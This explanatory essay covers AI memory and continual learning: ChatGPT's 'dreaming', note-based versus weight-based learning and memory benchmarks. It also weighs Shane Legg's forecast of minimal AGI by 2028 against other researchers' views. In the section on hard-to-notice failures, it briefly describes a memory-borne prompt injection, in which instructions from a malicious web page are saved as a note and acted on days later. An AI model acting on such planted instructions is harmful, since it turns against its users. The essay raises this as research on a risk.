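ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it depended on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember something, so it might have missed a passing remark. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past conversations and updates the memory without being asked. A new version followed in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories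 such as work and travel. The process also revises notes as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

The name "dreaming" recalls the brain's replay during sleep, but dreaming rewrites text for the model to read later rather than changing the network itself, as replay does in the cortex. In its account, OpenAI mentions no change to the model's weights. Glasp reports that in May 2026 Anthropic introduced its own "dreaming" for agents, which merges duplicate notes and removes outdated ones. The blogger Reece (2026) notes that the agents Codex and OpenClaw keep their memories in text files, which makes the memories fairly easy to inspect.

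Notes usually help language models, but more elaborate memory systems do not always help more. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models and found that every kind of memory worked better than none. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, adding a separate memory system gave a lower score than the agent's built-in memory alone.

An agent can also do worse when it applies a note to the wrong task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair several families of computer programs. When given only the notes from the relevant family, it scored 0.063 higher on average than with one shared memory. It scored 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its notes, so sharing one memory was slightly worse than never updating the notes.

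Other failures are harder to notice. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes agents that keep answering fluently after their memory has lost an exact detail. Xu, Dai and Zhang point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) that notes can also carry an attack from one day to the next. If the model reads a malicious web page on Tuesday and saves the page's instructions as a note, it may follow them on Friday.

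### Changing the weights

A developer could instead train the network on Monday's conversation, so that on Friday it knows about the allergy without looking anything up.

Test-time training adjusts some of a model's weights while the model is working, using the incoming text as training data. This compresses a long text into a fixed amount of memory. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon and colleagues (2025) reported that their version ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention on 128,000 tokens. But as *Continual Learning Exam* explains, the method contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps useful changes for later interactions.

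Sparse fine-tuning tries to limit forgetting by changing only a few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues used a network with a large set of memory slots and updated only those that the new text activated unusually strongly. The model's score on a standard set of factual questions fell by 11% after it learned new facts this way, compared with 89% when all its weights were trained on the same facts. Catastrophic forgetting therefore remains a serious problem when a model trains on a narrow set of new material.

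Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) changes the network's design so that different parts update at different speeds. This offers a range of speeds between the fast and slow learning that Legg had contrasted. Behrouz and colleagues tested the design on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

All these methods are awkward for a company with millions of users, because one copy of a network can serve many people, but personal weights would require the company to store and load a separate set of changes for each person. Correcting mistakes is also harder. If a doctor finds that Tom is no longer allergic, a program can delete a note about the allergy, but it has no simple way to delete that fact from the weights.

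The network may also fail to use what it has learned. After training on "Tom is allergic to nuts", it might correctly answer a question about Tom's allergies but still suggest an almond cake for him. Lampinen and colleagues found failures of this general kind, in which models had the knowledge in their weights but did not use it on a new task.

### Legg's proposal to combine them

In December 2025, Legg proposed storing new information outside the model first and training it into the weights later. In the Google DeepMind interview, he compared continual learning to starting a new job, where a person isn't expected to know everything at first but has to learn over time.

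In the cake example, the memory store would supply the information about Tom's allergy on Friday. That information might never need to be trained into the weights, but it would be worth training the model to ask about allergies before suggesting party food.

Context distillation could make that transfer. Suppose the model asks about allergies 95% of the time with a note reminding it to, and 20% of the time without one. Training would adjust the weights until the model without the note behaved like the model with it. Mixing older material into the training would help protect what the model already knew, much as replay does in the brain.

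Xu and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with retrieval for everyday use and a separate, carefully controlled process for changing the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether combining existing methods will be enough. Models may also need to do without the sharp boundary between learning in the context window and learning in the weights, since the brain's memory systems overlap in time.

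### Testing whether systems learn from experience

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scored models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

Newer benchmarks test whether a complete system, including its notes, gets better at a job. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) arranged tasks in sequences that let agents reuse parts of earlier solutions. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge on these sequences, but differed little on ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made agents worse.

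Asawa and colleagues measured learning more directly. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. An agent that learns the layout should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. They run each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question, then calculate

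gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 25%. That is close to the best average result across six kinds of task. The table compares several forms of memory on the same two models.

| Model | Form of memory | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the window | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
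| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses long histories | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes written by the model | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the window | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a retrieval system | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes written by the model | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

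With both models, keeping the full history worked better than having the model write notes. This fits the latent-learning results, because a full record preserves details that matter later but did not seem important enough to note at the time. But the tasks had only tens of questions or problems each, which favours keeping everything. Mem0, which uses retrieval, did match the full history on gain. The researchers did not test any method that changes the models' weights.

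*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels that build on earlier work, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Claude Opus 5 cleared 47.7% of all levels when it could revise a failed submission once, and finished 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol cleared 33.2% of levels.

Those figures alone are weak evidence about the effect of memory. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 46% of levels and finish about 24% of tasks, almost the same result. According to the benchmark's paper, isolating memory's contribution would require a further comparison with an agent whose memory is empty at the start of every task.

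### Are notes enough?

Some developers and researchers think long windows and good notes can replace weight updates for most purposes. If a window holds a million fragments and the current job needs half of it, 500,000 remain for notes. An agent that adds 2,000 fragments a day can work for 250 days before it runs out of room, and it can move details into documents that it opens only when needed. By then a more capable model will probably have replaced it, and the new model can inherit and shorten the notes.

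Notes should also improve, because developers can train a model to write them by rewarding it when a fresh copy of the model does better with the notes. *ContinualSkillBench* suggests that stronger models already benefit more reliably from maintaining a collection of skills. Notes can hold more than facts. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* describes a web-browsing agent whose notes began as simple reminders to look for page links and developed into rules for preventing mistakes.

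Xu and colleagues reply that notes are like a diary, which helps only if its owner consults it at the right moment. They cite research on physics students in which novices grouped problems by surface features, such as inclined planes, while experts, who had organised their knowledge differently, grouped them by principles, such as conservation of energy. They argue that a network with fixed weights never reorganises its knowledge in this way, however many notes it collects.

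They also estimate how many examples a system needs. Suppose a hospital stocks 100 drugs, which make 4,950 pairs, and has its own rule for which pairs are safe. If the notes cover a share c of the pairs, and the model gets at most a share α of the others right by reasoning from examples, its accuracy is at most

c + (1 − c) × α

If α is 0.6, reaching 90% accuracy requires notes on three quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700 cases. A model that learned the rule by changing its weights could need far fewer cases if the rule was simple enough.

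The advantage depends on α. If the notes contain the rule itself and the model can apply it, α may reach 0.9 and the advantage disappears. Xu and colleagues accept this, and they have not tested the argument on leading models with equal computing power for both approaches. The experiments they review have mixed results. Retrieval is often better for supplying new facts, but in one comparison agents did better when they stored lessons in their weights, especially on unfamiliar types of question.

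The reply is more convincing for skills that people cannot put into words. A mechanic may recognise a worn bearing by its sound without being able to describe the difference. A note to listen for a bad bearing cannot give a model the mechanic's practice. Much office work depends on facts, preferences and procedures that people already write down, so notes may well be enough for it.

### How much of the gap remains

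An assistant that keeps notes can now remember a name overnight, as in Legg's 2023 example, so the product as a whole has a memory between the context window and the weights. The model itself still starts every session with the same weights. Legg's point about sample efficiency has held up better, since the best system in the test by Asawa and colleagues achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available from experience.

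Legg also expected the solution to be a change in architecture. Companies have mostly managed without a new kind of network, by adding memory stores and programs that choose what an ordinary network reads. But if architecture includes the design of the whole system, a separate store for fast learning is close to what he recommended, and his 2025 proposal explicitly begins with one.

Few products yet take the later step in that proposal, which is to train stored experience back into the model. The nearest widely used equivalent is the release of a new model every few months. The new model may have been trained on earlier users' conversations, but it will still need a note to take Tom's allergy into account.

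## The forecast for 2028, and how others' views compare

Legg made his forecast long before the systems it now concerns existed. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he formed it around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though he had earlier dated it on his blog to 1999, the year the book came out. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable, so researchers would have good reason to look for them, and each success would attract more money.

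Legg also expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He was right, at least for text. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 220 million words, and developers now train language models on trillions.

Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from December 2009, gives Legg's estimate that year as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Legg thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years they would have generative models powerful enough to serve as the cortex of an AGI. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so this was a good guess. He was too optimistic about hardware. He expected computers that perform 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach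 that speed on the standard test did so in 2022.

At the end of 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and added that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve simple problems that were new to it. By 2019 most of these abilities existed, but only in separate systems. The closest match was DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, which could chat, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm, but did not process sound.

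### What the old curve implies

The 2009 forecast was a log-normal distribution with a mode (the single most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

Counting from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18. The formulas are

mode = e^(μ − σ²)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives 18/15 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) × ln(18/15), or about 0.12. The median, e^μ, is about 16.9 years, or near the end of 2026. The chance of AGI before 2028 is about 57%.

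This curve only roughly matches Legg's other statements. Its 90% range runs from mid-2019 to about 2040, starting and ending later than his own range. In answer to a 2011 questionnaire, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, whereas the curve reaches 90% in 2036. He seems to have been surer of the middle of the forecast than of its late tail.

Every year without AGI rules out some early dates, so the chance of AGI by a fixed deadline should fall unless there is encouraging news. The table compares what Legg said on four occasions with what the 2009 curve gives if AGI had not arrived by each of those dates.

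| Date | Legg's forecast | Curve: before 2028 | Curve: by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 40% | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 24% | 35% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| 25 November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | 14% | 26% |

By "by 2028", Legg seems to have meant the end of 2028, since he joked in 2023 that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. On that reading, his 50% in 2023 almost exactly matched the old curve. By September 2026, the same 50% was well above the curve, which had dropped to 28%.

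In November he raised the figure to 65% and may also have brought the deadline forward by a year. He gave no reasons, and the old curve does not explain the increase. It gives a probability of 14%, and getting from there to 65% would require evidence about eleven times as likely if AGI arrives in the next thirteen months as if it does not. The comparison also assumes that the definition of AGI has stayed the same, but Legg has refined his since 2009.

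*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives a more cautious forecast. It states that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less", and allows that AGI could take longer than a few years. The report has fourteen authors, so its wording may reflect a compromise.

### Minimal AGI and how to test for it

The recent forecasts are about Minimal AGI, Legg's later name for AGI as he defined it in 2023. He sets the bar no higher than what people can typically do, because many people would fail a higher one. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expects full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI.

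In the December 2025 interview with Google DeepMind, Legg guessed that Minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. He said models were weak at continual learning and visual reasoning. A model shown a red car and a more distant blue one might not work out which was really bigger. Models also had trouble counting the lines that meet at one point of a network diagram.

Legg's test for Minimal AGI has two stages. In the first, the system attempts perhaps thousands of tasks for which testers know typical human performance, and it fails if it falls below that level on any of them. In the second, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and the team can look inside the system to help find one. If the team finds no such task, Legg would say that for most practical purposes AGI has arrived.

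Nobody can run the first stage properly yet. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework Legg co-wrote, divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. It reports large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Learning is one of the abilities Legg says is missing, so 2028 could arrive before anyone has a good way to score his forecast.

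The framework would test what a whole system, including its built-in tools, can do, regardless of how it does it. A memory made up only of notes would therefore count. This means Legg's forecast for 2028 could be right even if he is wrong that a new architecture is needed.

Typical performance on everything is also a demanding standard, because most people would fall short in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share is larger because the faculties are correlated.

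The second stage would struggle to test slow learning. People often need six months or more to become good at a job, and a team with two months cannot watch a system do the same. The team would have to speed up the work or use shorter tasks, which might miss the weakness it was looking for.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that he thought AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one moment.

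This was not a formal claim. For years the term AGI had legal weight, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler himself thinks it has become a marketing term.

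Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less guarded. He declared that AGI had arrived five days after the release, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors (Revell, 2026). Legg isn't a neutral judge either, because he works for a competitor of OpenAI.

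Legg replied in an interview with the Financial Times later that month. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg thought it was too early to say AGI had been achieved. A Chinese account of the interview in 凤凰网, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that he kept his 50% forecast for Minimal AGI and argued that Astra did not seem to meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

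That account gives OpenAI's definition as the ability to do *most* economically valuable cognitive work, while Fortune says *all* economically valuable work. A system that did 60% of such work would meet the first definition but not the second. Neither Brockman nor Huang offered a measurement of that share. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a contract and booked a tennis court. These are useful skills, but they are little evidence of how much of the economy's work it could do.

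Legg's definition makes the question simpler, because a system that can't do some ordinary cognitive task is not AGI. Learning a job over several months is still a good candidate for such a task. Legg did predict in 2025 that the argument would eventually fade, because systems would become so generally capable that people would just call them AGI. Brockman's talk of what it is reasonable to "feel" is close to that usage, but Legg does not think systems are capable enough for it yet.

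### Other researchers' lists and dates

Several well-known researchers have made their own lists of what AI still lacks. Hassabis's statements are from 2026. The others in this table are from 2024 and 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026, and those researchers may have changed their minds since.

| Who | What is missing | New methods? | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Continual learning and visual reasoning | Yes, for continual learning | Minimal AGI: 65% before 2028 |
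| Demis Hassabis | Learning that changes the model over time | Yes | AGI in two to three years, from August 2026 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Continual learning, reliable computer use, better understanding of images and sound | Yes, but he calls the problems tractable | About a decade, from October 2025 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Learning on the job | Yes | 50% by 2032 for learning as well as a person does |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalising as well as people do | Yes | 5 to 20 years, from November 2025 |
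| Yann LeCun | Understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, planning | Yes, with a different kind of model at the centre | Several years, if not a decade, from 2024 |
| Richard Sutton | Goals, and learning from experience | Yes, in place of imitating text | None given |

Nearly everyone on the list mentions learning or memory. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came close to Legg's account when he said that people seem to distil the day's events into their brains during sleep and that language models have no equivalent. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, listed lasting memory and planning, which are roughly the two gaps Legg identified in 2023.

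Patel illustrated the problem with the example of teaching children the saxophone. Each child gets one attempt and is then sent away, and the teacher writes notes for the next child, who has never touched the instrument. However good the notes are, no pupil learns to play that way. Notes can't pass on this skill, or a mechanic's ear for a worn bearing, but they can pass on the skills needed for much office work.

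Legg has said that people who disagree about timelines are often using different definitions, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen. This explains only some of the differences in the table. Hassabis told CMSWire that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the highest levels, and that nobody had yet solved learning that changes the model. His definition matches Legg's definition of full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports a forecast from Hassabis that points to 2028 or 2029. Legg's figures of December 2025 put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. If Hassabis has kept his definition, he expects full AGI sooner than Legg did.

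Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail this test, so a system could fail it and still be Minimal AGI.

Patel disagrees with Legg about timing. Legg's Minimal AGI has to learn about as well as people typically do, and Patel gave even odds of that by 2032. He can't consistently also put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. Karpathy also disagrees with Legg about timing. He agreed that the problems could be solved, but his long experience of watching AI projects led him to expect each problem to take years.

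Sutton and LeCun disagree with Legg about what to start with. Legg starts with a very good predictor of text and adds what it lacks. Sutton, whose essay Patel had cited to Legg in 2023, thinks a system that imitates what people wrote has no goal in the world and no way to find out that it was wrong. He would start with an agent that learns from the results of its actions. LeCun would start with a model that learns how the physical world behaves, largely from video. The 2026 proofs count against the stronger versions of both views, since they came from language models trained further by reinforcement learning. But Sutton could fairly reply that rewarding a model for correct answers is a form of learning from results.

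Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, questions whether the gap matters. He told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not turn out to be a barrier, because broad training and long context windows could provide most of what is needed without it. He thought a "country of geniuses in a data center" was probably one to three years off. Definitions do matter here, because a model that already knows how to do most jobs could transform the economy even if it couldn't learn a new one as an employee would. Such a model would fit Amodei's description, but Legg's testers would still find a task it failed.

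### Unsolved problems and a near date

Legg and Hassabis both say that important research remains to be done, yet expect AGI within a few years. The combination seems odd, because nobody can schedule a discovery. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds that the industry seems to spend most of its money on scaling existing kinds of models and very little on the new science that Hassabis considers necessary.

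Arithmetic supports the objection. If Minimal AGI requires solving three independent problems, each would need about an 87% chance of being solved before 2028 to give a 65% chance of solving them all. With ten problems, each would need about a 96% chance. Legg himself described "quite a long tail" of tasks on which AI was still below human level.

The problems are probably not independent, though. Better training on images might fix both the cars and the network diagrams, and a general improvement in reasoning could remove dozens of failures at once. Not every gap needs a breakthrough, either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small changes rather than a few inventions like the transformer.

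Growth of this kind improves some abilities more than others. GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4 overall, but it was no better at storing long-term memories in the tests in *A Definition of AGI*. Later gains in memory came mostly from notes and retrieval rather than scale.

Forecasters' recent record favours Legg. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. If Legg's "about two years" stretched in the same proportion, Minimal AGI would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031. This range is only a rough guide, because a record of predicting steady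 progress over 18 months may not carry over to predicting the invention of a new way to learn.

AI systems can now also do some of the research themselves, and in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. An unsolved problem is therefore a weaker reason to expect a long delay than it was when Legg spoke to Patel. But an experiment on whether a system keeps learning through six months of work may take most of six months, whereas a computer can check a proof in hours. Only two such experiments, run one after the other, would fit between Legg's November forecast and the start of 2028.
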